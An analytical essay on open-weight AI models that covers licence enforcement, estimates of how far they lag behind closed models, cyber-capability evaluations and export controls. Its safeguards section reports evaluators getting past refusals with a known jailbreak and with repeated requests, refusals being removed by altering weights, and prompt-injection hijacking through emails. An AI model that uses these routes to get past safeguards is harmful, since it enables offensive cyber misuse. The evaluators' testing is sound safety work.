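In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama 2. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They expected later versions of ChatBIT to help with strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, had also used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare.

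Meta called the use unauthorised and contrary to its policy. It had strong evidence, because the researchers had described their work in published papers, but it had no account to close and no way to delete their copies. Ending the licence would have legally obliged the researchers to delete the model, but Meta could not have enforced this, because an American court order would have had no force in Beijing. A few days later Meta lifted its ban on military use for American defence agencies and their contractors, the military users most likely to have obeyed it.

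Meta's failure to enforce the condition probably gave the Chinese military little, because the researchers could have used a better Chinese model without accepting Meta's terms. Llama 2 13B scores 105 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, while Alibaba's Qwen-14B scores 112 and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scores 117. Both Chinese models had been available since autumn 2023.

There appears to be no public case of a developer stopping someone from using an open model for a forbidden purpose. The law does not rule out such enforcement. In 2008 an American appeals court held that the author of free software for model railways could use copyright to enforce the terms of his licence. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. The question arises because a training process, rather than a person, sets the numbers. Even a developer with a clear legal right would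 first have to learn about the misuse, and few violators publish what they did.

Use restrictions probably influence companies that employ lawyers and have assets under the jurisdiction of American courts. These companies can also do harm, but a ban on espionage is mainly meant to stop other users.

### How many months behind

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning the age of the closed model that the best open model can match. They use different tests and define a match differently.

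Using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores, which is a lenient standard. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag was six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

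The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, uses the tasks each model solves to estimate the tasks' difficulty and the models' ability, then checks when American models reached the same level. In the spring it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek's own estimate, according to Gordon, was three to six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

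AISI measures only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. It also ran the models ten times through the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it had used to test GPT-5.5 and an early Mythos model. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

These are the most recent estimates, including two later ones summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

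| Evaluator and date | Skill | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Cyber, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
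| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Open models as a group | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The lowest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are probably too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. It also notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

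The estimates do not show that open models are steadily catching up. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released in early and mid-2025. Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, but the two groups used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened again.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the newest model is. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60. The bargaining model's *g* depends on what those nine points are worth to a particular buyer.

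### Equal at mathematics, far behind at hacking

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap with American models varies by skill. CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters during the tests to measure their best performance.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
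| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The models are nearly equal on mathematics and science questions, partly because the tests are now too easy to show differences between them. GLM-5.2 is far behind on software and hacking. It did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

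Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in late July, narrowed the gap with the best American models in hacking. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

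But K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so this is only evidence about small, poorly protected companies. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An open model can evidently be half a year behind the best closed one and still be good enough for a serious attack.

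### What the safeguards stopped

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a known jailbreak. It never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to develop exploits without giving an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

Other open models resisted even less. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts at the offensive work they set.

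The testers varied only their prompts. Someone with the weights can also alter the model to remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded, though American closed models held out longer against an automated search for new ones. Developers have a commercial reason to make models resist hijacking because this protects the company that runs the model, whereas few customers will pay for a model to refuse help with a pathogen, since that protects other people.

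Weaker refusals also help some legitimate users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt within a week as a ransomware gang can.

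### Who uses Chinese open models

The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports in *Two Loops* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family of models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 adapted versions. Researchers at Stanford found that 63% of the newly adapted models on the site in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. By August 2026, four of the five best open models came from China, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Chinese models have also led usage on OpenRouter since the spring.

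Hugging Face has been hard to reach from mainland China since 2023, so much of this activity probably takes place elsewhere. Counts of downloads and adapted versions also do not show how many people rely on a model. One company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, while a ministry may download it once and use it for years. Hobbyists make many of the adapted versions, some of which have few users. The figures do not divide users by country or separate experiments from products. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urge governments to base policy on detailed knowledge of how people use these models, which the public counts do not provide.

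Judging by revenue, closed suppliers do not seem to have lost their best customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They also say that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model in early 2025. If they are right, open models became a real commercial alternative only in mid-2026, and buyers have had little time to respond.

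### Can a free model defeat every condition on a paid one?

Anthropic can enforce safety conditions on its hosted models by blocking requests or closing accounts, even when anyone can download a similar model for free. The free alternative makes buyers less likely to accept those conditions, because they lose less by leaving. Many critics of export controls confuse enforcement with acceptance when they argue that free alternatives make conditions on paid models pointless.

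For some work, a customer can switch to a cheaper model and lose nothing. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. If all of a customer's tasks are like this, the cheaper model is better value, and only the cost of switching would keep the customer with the more expensive supplier.

A customer that needs the newest model is in a different position. Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January with conditions that cost a customer 3 a month, or 36 over a year. Moving to an open model costs 6, and each customer must choose for the whole year. Until an open model catches up, the hosted model is worth 10 a month more to a security firm, which has to find flaws before attackers do, and 1 a month more to an insurer that uses it to sort letters.

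| Months until an open model catches up | Most the security firm would accept | Most the insurer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 10 |
| 6 | 66 | 12 |
| 8 | 86 | 14 |

At every lag in the table, the security firm accepts the conditions and the insurer refuses them. The difference depends much more on each customer's need for the newest ability than on the length of the lag.

If customers can leave in any month and the lag is six months, the security firm has no reason to stay in July, because the remaining conditions would cost it 18 and leaving would cost 6. The supplier can keep the firm by releasing a better model that month to open a new gap. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, so a leading developer can renew its leverage before its old lead runs out. Any delay would give its customers a chance to leave.

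Criminals respond differently from either customer, because a misuse filter blocks what they want. They will move at once to an open model, even a weaker one. A filter on the best hosted model therefore denies them only the abilities that open models lack, and only until an open model gains them. AISI describes this period as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws. Four to seven months may be long enough to fix a browser, but many hospitals and small companies take longer to update their systems.

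### Hosting, support, hardware and trust

Even with open weights, the largest models need expensive hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.4 terabytes of fast memory at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 18 of them just to load the model. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $490,000.

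Most users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which has an address, a bank account and orders with Nvidia. A government can require that company to log use or install filters, whoever trained the model. BIS similarly requires data centres to check for large Chinese customers. Such conditions would not reach people who run small models at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems within a year or less.

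Developers of open models also want a continuing relationship with their users. BOFIT explains that Chinese companies hope to earn money from cloud and support services for businesses that build on their models. A business that buys such a service has a continuing supplier, which could refuse to help with a forbidden use but could not stop the business from using the model without help.

The US government has more leverage over the use of open-weight models through chips than Meta has through its licences. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips, as most users outside China presumably do, and the US attaches conditions to the export of those chips. The government's leverage will shrink as developers adapt their models to Chinese chips, as DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's.

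Buyers can have reasons to trust or distrust either country's models. Gordon reports that after the June order, Z.ai told customers that nobody should be able to withdraw advanced AI from them at any moment. For a foreign government, a model that no one can recall is more dependable than one that Washington can switch off. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes Beijing offering developing countries complete control over their own digital infrastructure, but notes the sceptical reply that adopting Chinese models also ties a country's economy to China. A bank may also worry about what a foreign developer trained into a model, and it cannot tell from the weights alone what the model was trained to do.

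### China reserves the right to stop

China has begun to regulate open releases but has not stopped them. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology and promises simplified licences for open-source exports. The draft does not cover models already published. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

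Exporters had to start registering some transfers on the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that an account linked to state television said companies could continue business "as usual". The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

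The Chinese draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access that Washington treated as an export in June. If Beijing applied its licences strictly, foreign users would have to switch from downloaded Chinese models to hosted ones, which Chinese companies can monitor and shut off. This would give Beijing the leverage over foreign customers that it gives up whenever a laboratory publishes its weights.

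AsiaOne reports that China's commerce ministry gave safety as one reason for the controls, saying they should help prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. China and the United States also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting advanced AI incidents in September. An agreement not to publish the weights of models above some level of hacking ability would be a shared minimum condition, but the United States has not moved in that direction. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The Diffusion Rule similarly exempted published weights.

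China also has strong reasons to keep publishing open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American limits on computing power. It predicts a graded system, in which developers could release some models freely but would have to keep others for domestic use. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the authorities already control the Chinese internet closely. He thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

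Some companies are moving towards open weights and others away from them. Meta, whose Llama licence had the best-known use conditions, did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Alibaba released the weights of a flagship model for the first time in August, according to Lv (2026), *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

American conditions on chips may slow the next open models more than any licence does. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Chinese laboratories to the November rule about overseas data centres and to new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against copying through distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026).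 In the example above, if a delay lengthened the lag from six months to eight, the most the security firm would accept would rise from 66 to 86, and the insurer would still refuse.
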